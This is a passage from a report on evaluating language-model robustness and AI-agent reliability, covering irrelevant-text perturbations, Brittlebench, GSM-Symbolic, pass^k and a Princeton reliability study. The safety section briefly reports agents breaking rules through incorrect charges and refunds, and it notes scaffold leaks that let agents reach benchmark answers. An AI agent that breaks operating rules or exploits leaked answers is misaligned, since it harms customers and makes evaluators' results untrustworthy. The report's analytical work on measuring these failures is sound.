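| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 / 10.0 | +0.6 / 12.2 | 0.0 / 4.3 | −0.9 / 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 / 26.2 | −0.8 / 21.7 | −1.5 / 18.8 | +0.4 / 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 / 19.7 | −0.9 / 22.7 | −0.2 / 5.4 | −0.7 / 11.8 |
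| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 / 15.9 | −0.2 / 7.7 | −0.2 / 4.2 | −5.9 / 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 / 21.4 | +0.6 / 22.7 | −1.1 / 15.6 | −0.4 / 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 / 47.3 | −3.0 / 53.2 | 0.0 / 12.2 | −1.8 / 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 / 15.3 | −2.1 / 8.5 | −0.2 / 3.3 | −0.5 / 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 / 17.6 | +8.5 / 21.5 | +0.7 / 10.6 | −2.0 / 34.4 |

In 27 of the 32 cases, the average changed by at most 2.1 points. GPT-5.5's average changed by at most 0.9 points, but its worst tenth fell by up to 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3's worst tenth fell by up to 53.2 points.

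The correction is probably a little too strong, because when a question has a large real change, chance is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it. Zhang and colleagues also chose the worst tenth using half of the attempts and measured the loss on the other half. This gave a higher figure in 31 of the 32 cases, and the largest losses were 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 for Mistral Large 3.

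The correct answer to one of the affected questions is 22 / 2 + 9 = 20. GPT-5.4 began its answer with 19 whether or not the nonsense came before the question. Without the nonsense, it reached 20 while explaining its answer and corrected itself. In a response with the nonsense, it ended its explanation with 11 + 9 = 19.

Nobody could have identified these questions by reading them. Changes on individual questions did not correlate across models on MMLU-Pro, and ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than clear ones. Questions that a model already got wrong some of the time tended to change more (a rank correlation of 0.21), but accuracy on them could rise or fall. Developers therefore have to test their particular model to find out which questions are at risk.

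Few users put pages of nonsense before a question, so Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with random web pages, random real tokens, and a series of other questions with answers. All of these caused instability. The earlier questions and answers caused the most, which is a concern for long conversations. Some, but not all, of the questions affected by one kind of text were also affected by another.

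### Newer models and reasoning

GPT-5.5 was steadier than GPT-5.4 on three of the four benchmarks. On SimpleQA, its worst-tenth loss was higher, at 11.0 points against 7.4, but that difference is within the margin of error, and GPT-5.5 started from a higher accuracy (50% against 31%). The change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 is less clear. Worst-tenth loss rose from 19.7 to 26.2 points on MMLU-Pro, again within the margin of error, and fell slightly on GPQA. It rose sharply on Humanity's Last Exam, but GPT-4.1 got only 3.8% of those questions right, so its accuracy could not fall far.

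Reasoning before answering makes models more accurate and steadier. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 78.0% to 81.2% and cut its worst-tenth loss from 19.7 points to 6.4. On SimpleQA, where reasoning helps less because the task is to recall a fact, the loss fell only from 11.8 points to 7.6. GPT-5.4 became nearly as steady as GPT-5.5 when both used a low reasoning setting. Raising the setting from medium to high did not reduce worst-tenth loss further for either model. People who leave reasoning on should therefore still see some instability, but less than the table suggests.

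### Does training make models less stable?

The best way to look for an absolute decline is to compare training stages. Olmo 3 7B's developers publish checkpoints from each stage. Zhang and colleagues tested checkpoints of this model on MMLU with 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

| Stage | MMLU score | Instability and worst-tenth loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Rises | Appear gradually |
| Midtraining (further pretraining on selected data) | Keeps rising | Jump at first, then settle at lower values |
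| Supervised fine-tuning | Changes modestly | Rise substantially |
| Direct preference optimization | Rises further | Rise further |

They also compared two base models with their post-trained versions, and three versions of Olmo 3 midtrained on different data. Below, each score with irrelevant text is the ordinary score plus the average change.

| Comparison | Score | Score with irrelevant text | Worst-tenth loss |
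|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, base and post-trained | 58.5% → 78.5% | 58.0% → 78.4% | 24.5 → 40.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, base and post-trained | 72.5% → 73.8% | 71.5% → 69.3% | 13.7 → 21.3 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining on question answering | 25.4% → 44.9% | 23.3% → 43.3% | 17.7 → 20.0 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining on mathematics and code | 25.4% → 43.1% | 23.3% → 41.8% | 17.7 → 16.1 |
| Olmo 3, final midtraining mixture | 25.4% → 47.4% | 23.3% → 45.3% | 17.7 → 22.1 |

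Taken at face value, the Gemma and Qwen pairs show absolute declines in robustness, since worst-tenth loss grew even as the score rose. In the Olmo versions, training on mathematics and code added 17.7 points and slightly reduced the loss, so a higher score doesn't have to bring more instability. But Olmo 3 started at the level of random guessing on a four-option test, so we can infer little from its initial instability about how robust its abilities were.

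#### Room to fall

A more accurate model has more right answers to lose. Post-training multiplied Gemma's score by 1.34 and raised its worst-tenth loss from 24.5 to 40.7 points. If the loss had grown in proportion to the score, it would have reached about 33 points, an increase roughly half as large as the actual one. Proportional growth is only a guess at the effect of extra accuracy, but it suggests that the 16-point increase overstates any loss of robustness. With irrelevant text in front of the questions, the post-trained Gemma still scored 20 points higher than the base model.

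This explanation doesn't fit Qwen. Its score rose by only 1.3 points, but its worst-tenth loss grew by more than half and its score with irrelevant text fell by 2.2 points. Qwen is therefore better evidence of a decline, although its score gain was small and the test had only 500 questions.

#### Sharper probabilities

The second difficulty affects both pairs. Zhang and colleagues scored these open models by the probability each gave to the letter of the right option, without sampling answers, so the scores are average probabilities rather than shares of right answers. Post-training tends to make models more confident, as the calibration results for earlier Gemma and Qwen models showed, and this pushes such probabilities towards 0 or 1.

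Sharpening alone can enlarge the measured swings in probability. Suppose irrelevant text moves the log-odds of the right answer to a two-option question from 0.5 to −0.5. Its probability falls 24 points, from 62% to 38%. If sharpening multiplies all the model's log-odds by four, the same text moves them from 2 to −2, and the probability falls 76 points, from 88% to 12%. The model's preferred option flips in both cases, so sharpening has not changed the text's effect on its choice. Sharpening has the opposite effect on questions where the model has a clear preference. When the text moves the log-odds from 2 to 1, the probability falls 15 points before sharpening but only 2 points after. Sharpening therefore concentrates the losses in a few close questions, and worst-tenth loss measures such concentrated losses.

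Sharpening may also account for part of Gemma's 20-point gain, since a model that already gave the right options the most probability would score higher just by giving them more.

Someone who samples answers from the model would still see the larger swings, because the right answer would appear 88% of the time without the text and 12% with it. But the swings wouldn't show that post-training had made the model's preferences easier to disturb. Researchers could test that by counting how often the preferred option changes, which sharpening alone cannot affect. Until someone does, these results suggest an absolute decline but don't establish one.

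### Typing errors, padding and paraphrase

Changing the question itself can lower a model's average accuracy as well as change which questions it answers correctly. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied four kinds of change to standard benchmarks. Word-level changes include typing errors and split or merged words. Padding adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing rewords the question. Human annotators and an AI judge checked samples of the altered questions, and in 99.8% of the judged cases the altered question kept all the crucial information.

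The table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
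| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Each figure comes from the worst of several changes, so it overstates how much a user's typical mistake would lower the score. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%.

Romanou and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't solve the problem, since frontier models are also sensitive. Their results support this for word-level changes, where every model in the table lost between 6.5 and 9.4 points. For the other kinds of change, the larger Llama 3.1 model lost far less than the smaller one, or both lost equally little. Clean benchmarks don't measure this weakness, but in the study's only comparison of successive models, Llama 3.3 70B was steadier on average than its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B.

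#### How much of the variance is brittleness?

Romanou and colleagues also compute a brittleness score. If a model gets question i right in a share pᵢ of its versions, the variance of its results splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The second part comes from questions whose outcome depends on the version. Brittleness is this part's share of the total, and it was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Because each model answered each version only once, brittleness also includes any variation between identical runs.

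A rise in brittleness doesn't necessarily mean a model has become less stable. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in every version, 10 wrong in every version and 10 right in half of the versions. Its accuracy is 85% and the total variance is 0.1275, of which 0.025 comes from differences between versions of the same question, so brittleness is 20%. A successor learns the ten questions that the old model always got wrong and is otherwise the same. Accuracy rises to 95% and brittleness to 53%, though no question has become less stable. Romanou and colleagues similarly interpret a high share on MMLU as a sign that many models have reached similar levels on the test.

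The results matter more directly for choosing between models. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Some of these changes in ranking will be two close models swapping ranks, but quotation marks and line breaks around a prompt with no worked examples reduced the rank correlation with the original order to between 0.63 and 0.67.

Step-by-step reasoning helped less here than in the experiments with irrelevant text. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.79 points to word-level changes without it and 2.38 points with it. This may be because typing errors and missing words damage the question the model has to reason about, while irrelevant text leaves it intact. The two studies also used different models and measures, so their results are only loosely comparable.

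### Altered versions of simple problems

A third kind of test keeps the structure of a problem and changes its details. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A harder variant adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. One problem mentions that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and models subtracted the five from the total.

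| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as a sign that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. The paper has often been cited for the view that benchmark scores in mathematics don't reflect real reasoning.

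The evidence from changing names and numbers is weak. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, only four of those eight changes remained significant. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their drops are not significant under a different test that other researchers prefer. A comparison with only 100 original problems can easily miss a real drop of a few points, so the re-evaluation doesn't prove that the models were robust. The fact that nearly all the models dropped doesn't strengthen the evidence, because they all took the same test and slightly harder variants would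 have lowered every score.

The irrelevant clauses caused drops far too large to be due to chance, though some of the clauses are arguably ambiguous. In one problem, the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might also subtract the donations. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the causes using new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.7. The misleading clause lowered accuracy by roughly 10 points, and filler that contained the same numbers but had no bearing on the calculation lowered it by 5 to 7. Filler without digits made no detectable difference to average accuracy. So the numbers themselves cause part of the drop, and a clause that suggests a calculation adds to it.

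Mirzadeh and colleagues write that more recent models declined more when the irrelevant clause was added. This is true in percentage points. Phi-2 lost 42 points and the newer Phi-3.5-mini lost 66. But this is not an absolute decline in the sense used here, because Phi-3.5-mini still solved twice as many of the altered problems as Phi-2. It also kept a slightly larger share of its original accuracy, 25% compared with 21%.

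#### The Alice problem

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used an even simpler question: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They varied only the numbers, none of them above seven, and asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 got one version right nearly every time and another almost never. The large swings in accuracy mostly disappeared on control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. The models could read and add the numbers, so trouble with arithmetic doesn't explain the result.

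Reasoning models did much better than conventional ones on related problems, but most models' scores still varied widely between versions of a problem. High scores on hard mathematics did not guarantee high scores on these problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 but 58.8% on a version of the problem about friends instead of siblings. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94.3% and 0.3% on the same two tests.

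A figure like 0.3% comes from one template, so it does not by itself show a general collapse. A model that consistently misreads that template will fail every version of it. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems lack variety. The swings between versions are harder to explain this way, since a consistent misreading should give the same result whatever the numbers are.

Two of the strongest reasoning models that Nezhurina and colleagues tested, o1-preview and o3-mini, had scores that varied little and averaged above 70%. They can't rule out that these models had seen similar problems in training. After the original problem became public, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved it almost perfectly but failed on a closely related problem that was not yet public.

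#### Searching for the versions that fail

Testing random versions may also miss the worst cases, so Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, search for them. They measure how far a model's response to one version differs from its correct responses to other versions of the same template, as a sign of difficulty. They replace one name or number at a time and keep the replacements that increase this distance. The resulting problems caused performance drops up to five times as large as random sampling did.

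This is closer to an attacker's search than to the ordinary changes that robustness covers in this report, although a user could ask any of the problems it finds. It shows that an average over random versions can hide a minority of difficult ones.

All these studies of simple problems tested older models, which limits what they show about current systems. GPT-4o, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 are several generations old, and Mondorf and colleagues used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models. The best evidence on more recent models is that GPT-5.5 stayed steady when given meaningless text and Claude Opus 4.5 had modest losses in *Brittlebench*. These results come from other kinds of tests, so they don't show how either model would do on altered word problems.

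### The case that robustness comes with performance

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should worry less about robustness, because models become robust on a task once they are good enough at it. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question in 24 configurations, combining two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions (one without noise) and two sampling temperatures. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24.

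Across the 54 model–dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this consistency. On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 95–97% and consistency was 81–94%. Both were much lower on hard datasets such as GPQA. Results were similar when counting only questions that a model always got right, so they don't depend on models being consistently wrong.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare this consistency with a random baseline to show that high accuracy doesn't produce it automatically. The baseline has the same chance of answering each question correctly, equal to the model's accuracy p, so its chance of 24 right answers in a row is p²⁴, or 29% for an accuracy of 95%. The models easily beat this baseline.

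But almost any model would beat this baseline, because questions differ in difficulty. If a model always gets 95 of 100 questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the other five, its consistency is 100%, with no special robustness required. A model that always gets 90 questions right and answers the other ten by tossing a coin also has an accuracy of 95%. Its consistency is 90%, which is 61 points above the baseline, even though its answers to those ten questions are as unstable as possible. A better baseline would be the model's consistency when one configuration is repeated 24 times.

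The 92.4% is also less informative than it sounds. Consistency and accuracy are calculated from the same answers, so one wrong answer among 24 lowers both. Accuracy also varies mostly between datasets, from an average of 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB. The correlation therefore mainly shows that models answer easy datasets consistently. A change that raises a model's score on one dataset may not make its answers there more consistent. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%, respectively. Someone choosing between the two models by accuracy alone would miss that 22-point difference.

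However, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues are right when accuracy is close to 100%. If a model still averages 99% after someone adds irrelevant text, only 1% of its answers are wrong. Even if all those errors fell in one tenth of the questions, accuracy there would be 90%, so worst-tenth loss could not exceed 10 points. With an average of 95%, the limit is 50 points, and at 90% or below, the model could get every question in that tenth wrong.

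When a model has nearly mastered a task, its high accuracy is thus good evidence of stability, provided the test included the kinds of changes users will make. But developers tend to replace a benchmark once models approach the top score. The headline scores then come from newer, harder tests, where models are often still in the range in which accuracy doesn't limit how unstable their answers can be.

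## Consistency of AI agents across repeated runs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser or an airline's booking system. Its results can vary between runs of the same task. A programmer who reviews a coding assistant's work can discard the bad results, but when an agent issues refunds by itself, nobody reviews them first. An agent's mean success rate shows how many failures to expect, but not whether the same requests fail every time.

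### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent has a chance pᵢ of succeeding at task i, and each run is independent of the others. Two measures describe what happens over k runs:

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k, the chance of at least one success

pass^k = average of pᵢ^k, the chance that every run succeeds

An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has the same expected score as one with an 80% chance of solving any task, but the first agent's results are more consistent across repeated runs.

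| | Solves the same 80% every time | Has an 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 32.8% |

Suppose two agents have the same average success rate, but the first always fails on the same requests and the second fails on different requests each run. If a program can check the results, the second agent is more useful, because someone can run it until it succeeds. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), a gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that a model can produce but does not produce consistently. If nobody checks the results, both agents make the same number of errors on average. But a company could find the first agent's failures in testing and send those requests to people, which it could not do for the second agent because testing would not reveal which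 requests will fail.

The true pᵢ is unknown, so researchers estimate pass^k from n runs. *WRIT* (2026), which credits the measure to the 2024 benchmark τ-bench, gives the usual estimator for a task with c successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the estimate is the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the observed success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), τ-bench showed that agents with 60% accuracy on a single run may be consistent across several trials only 25% of the time.

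### A score for consistency alone

A low pass^k can come from low accuracy as well as from inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a separate measure:

outcome consistency = average of (2p̂ᵢ − 1)²

where p̂ᵢ is the observed share of successful runs on task i. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. With the true probabilities, the first agent above would score 1 and the second 0.36.

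With only a few runs, chance makes agents look more consistent than they are. If the true score is S, the expected score from K runs is S + (1 − S)/K. Over five runs, the second agent would average 0.49, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on each task would average 0.20 instead of 0. Low scores are inflated most, but agents with the same true score are inflated equally on average.

The formula corrects the preprint's version, which gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. The earlier scores were therefore the share of tasks with the same result in all five runs. This affects the widely available figure of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper* when they announced the preprint.

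An agent that fails every time also scores high on outcome consistency. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, avoids this problem by splitting agreement between runs into cases that are right every time and cases with the same wrong verdict every time. Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy, because an agent with average accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)². An agent that nearly always fails must therefore score high.

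### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights, and a run succeeds if the booking database ends in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so they used the other 26.

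The study measures four dimensions of reliability:

- Consistency covers outcomes, the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses, over five runs of each task.
- Robustness compares accuracy with and without changes to the task: paraphrases with typing errors and abbreviations, simulated tool failures, and new field names or date formats.
- Predictability comes from asking the agent, once it has finished, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.
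- Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are. GPT-4o judged this from the record of each run.

Overall reliability is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

The table shows three of the 15 models, with scores averaged over the two benchmarks. Calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error, discrimination is AUROC, and compliance is the share of tasks with no broken rules. Higher is better in every row.

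| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 46.7% | 71.1% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

#### Consistency

Outcome consistency stayed low in many recent models. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on GAIA was 0.60, or about 0.50 after correcting for the small number of runs. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action in each run but took them in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

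Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their results vary. Another explanation is that smaller models consistently fail the same questions. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.84 for outcome consistency on GAIA, level with the best of the 15 models, but it solved only 12.9% of the questions. With that accuracy, its consistency score could not have been below 0.55, whereas GPT-5.5's could have been as low as 0.07.

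The test settings also differed. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this, so they ran at their default settings. For both reasons, the drop from 0.80 to 0.71 in the table is weak evidence that agents have become less consistent.

#### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration improved markedly, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign that post-training is getting better at reducing overconfidence. But an overconfident model's calibration error also falls when its accuracy rises. In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, calibration error is 0.272 and accuracy is 60.3%. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, they are 0.110 and 79.5%. If both models were overconfident throughout, as the study's plots suggest, their average confidence was about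 88% and 91%. In that case, GPT-5.5 was no less confident than GPT-5.2, and its higher accuracy explains the whole improvement on this benchmark.

Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, generally improved on τ-bench but got worse for some of the newest models on GAIA. In Princeton's *Benchmark* table for GAIA, the most accurate agent solved 79.2% of the questions but had an AUROC of only 0.57, close to chance. Of the ten agents with accuracy below 55%, nine had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.80.

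This is the study's clearest sign of an absolute decline, although the cause is uncertain. The questions a strong agent still gets wrong may be the ones whose difficulty is hardest to notice. Wrong answer keys could also contribute, because they would count a strong agent's confident, correct answers as confident errors. When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent.

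#### Robustness and safety

Most agents performed well despite tool failures and changed data formats, but some lost much of their accuracy when the instructions were reworded. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their ordinary accuracy when tasks were paraphrased.

The high scores for tool failures may reflect an easy test. The researchers set 20% of tool calls to fail, but according to their pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent sees a failure in about 2% of calls. Near-perfect scores therefore do not show that an agent can handle frequent failures.

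Newer models broke far fewer rules. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a compliance score of 0.359, so the model broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks. GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

#### How large is the lag?

Reliability improved, but accuracy improved more. The size of the difference depends on how it is measured. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, accuracy more than quadrupled, while overall reliability rose only from 0.69 to 0.84. The difference is much smaller when measured by distance from a perfect score, with the error rate falling by 65% and the shortfall in reliability by 48%.

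Most of that gain in reliability came from predictability, which rose from 0.43 to 0.82. The combined consistency score was 0.72 for both models, and robustness rose by only 0.04. The study scores predictability as 1 minus the Brier score, which tends to improve with accuracy, so part of the rise in reliability is a rise in accuracy counted again.

In the announcement of the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability can improve quickly even if it improves more slowly than accuracy. If the trend at the time continued linearly, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

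### Objections to the study

Both benchmarks are small. With 26 tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about eight percentage points if the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at each task. Repeating the tasks five times does little to reduce that error, because most of it comes from which tasks the benchmark includes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.829 for outcome consistency on τ-bench and GPT-5.2 scored 0.795, a difference too small to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of what agents do.

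The researchers also used one scaffold per benchmark. A scaffold is the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its steps. A different scaffold could change how often the agent recovers from an error. The researchers plan to test widely used ones such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Until then, the results apply to combinations of a model and a scaffold, so they can't show that the model alone causes a weakness.

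Faults in the GAIA scaffold also affected the earlier results. Princeton researchers found three ways agents could reach the answers: a file that contained them, folder names that identified the benchmark, and copies of the answers online. The final results come from runs made after the researchers fixed these leaks, and accuracy still generally rose faster than reliability.

#### Equal weights

Averaging the dimensions equally can hide a weakness, just as a headline score can. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 ranked eighth of the 15 agents for overall reliability, but 14th for consistency and joint second for predictability. A company that needs the same decision for every customer should care most about the consistency rank. Rabanser and colleagues say that users can change the weights and should look at the individual measures. They also say that they fixed the list of measures before running the experiments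 so that their expectations about the results could not influence which measures they chose.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing agents in finance, uses many of the same measures but doesn't combine them into a single score. It recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing. This approach seems better than a single score when failure on one dimension would rule an agent out.

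#### Do varied paths matter?

An agent loses points for consistency if it reaches the right result by a different route each time. Rabanser and colleagues defend this penalty because varied routes make an agent harder to audit, and its failures may vary too. They agree that variety can be useful, since an agent that tries several approaches may get around an obstacle, and a brainstorming tool should not give the same ideas every time. They suggest leaving this measure out for such uses.

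On GAIA, GPT-5.5 has an outcome consistency of 0.60, slightly lower than its combined consistency score of 0.61. Its low combined score therefore doesn't come from penalising harmless variation in how the agent works.

### Larger tests from the second half of 2026

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* includes no models released after May 2026. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (August 2026) tests newer models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. It supports the claim that agents are often inconsistent, but it also shows a large improvement.

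GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks and failed in all 20 on 77. Its results varied between runs on the other 386 tasks, about three-quarters of the benchmark. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% in all 20 runs (pass^20).

GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent than GPT-5.2:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 46.3% | 58.3% |
| pass^20 | 11.8% | 46.9% |
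| pass^20 as a share of pass@1 | 25% | 80% |

The pass^20 figures somewhat overestimate how often an agent succeeds 20 times in a row, because the study raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs therefore counts as 36% of a success. If only tasks with 20 successes are counted, GPT-5.2's figure is 44 of 507, or 8.7%. The overestimate is far too small to explain a fourfold difference between the models.

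In this comparison, consistency improved much faster than accuracy, so slow progress on consistency is not a general rule for new models. The comparison covers only one pair of models on one benchmark, but it includes many more tasks and runs than the Princeton study. The improvement is not universal, since GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass^20 of 22.0% and Qwen3.8-27B had 10.9%.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found large differences between agents. Across 50 repeated tasks, results varied on 18% of tasks for GPT-Sol and 46% for Sonnet. When repeating tasks, agents tended to do worse on those they had passed in the recorded benchmark run and better on those they had failed, as one would expect if luck had helped decide many of the original results. The average change was at most 0.03 for every model, so the benchmark average concealed the variation.

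Some failures recur from run to run. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. In one category, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the same failures tended to recur. Rerunning such tasks and choosing the most common answer would not help. An agent that keeps failing in the same way needs a new ability or a rule for handing the task to a person.

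### Does capability make reliability measures redundant?

An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. One could therefore argue that developers should simply improve accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues made a similar argument about robustness on single questions.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy. Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, like the two in the first example, where developers can predict the failures of only one agent.

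The more often an agent repeats a task, the closer to perfect it must be to succeed every time. If runs are independent and average accuracy is a, then pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, lies between a^k and a. The table gives the range for 100 repetitions.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible pass^100 | Highest possible pass^100 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
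| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

Consistency makes an enormous difference at 99% accuracy but almost none at 99.999%. This fits the view of Rabanser and colleagues that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. The severity of the remaining failures matters even then.

Current agents are well below that range on the benchmarks described here. In the August test, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for accuracy on a single run but second for pass^20. A company that chose by single-run accuracy alone could have picked an agent less likely to succeed in all 20 runs.

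## How to test for fragility that an average hides

A team that suspects a new model has lost robustness can check for it in nine steps. If the team tests only that model, most of the steps can show a weakness but not a decline or a lag. To show either of those, the team needs to compare the model with a second model or an earlier checkpoint.

| Step | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Fix the suspected loss and its measure in advance | Nothing by itself, but it stops the team from picking whichever measure happened to fall |
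| Run the old and new models on the same items | Absolute decline and lag |
| Compare the results item by item | Absolute decline on some items that gains on others offset |
| Split the items into subgroups | Unmeasured weakness, or decline and lag with two models |
| Alter the inputs | Unmeasured weakness, or decline and lag with two models |
| Repeat the runs | Inconsistency, which may be an unmeasured weakness, a lag or a decline |
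| Record confidence | Poor calibration or discrimination, which may be any of the same three |
| Hold back a private set | Inflated score |
| Monitor after release | Absolute decline after an update, and weaknesses on inputs the team never tried |

### Deciding in advance what counts as a loss

Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness shows what the team has to write down before it sees the results: what should stay stable, what will change, over what range and within what tolerance. For example, accuracy on questions with one typing error per sentence must not fall by more than two points from the old model to the new one. A team that instead looks through 20 measures after the results are in will probably find one that fell by chance.

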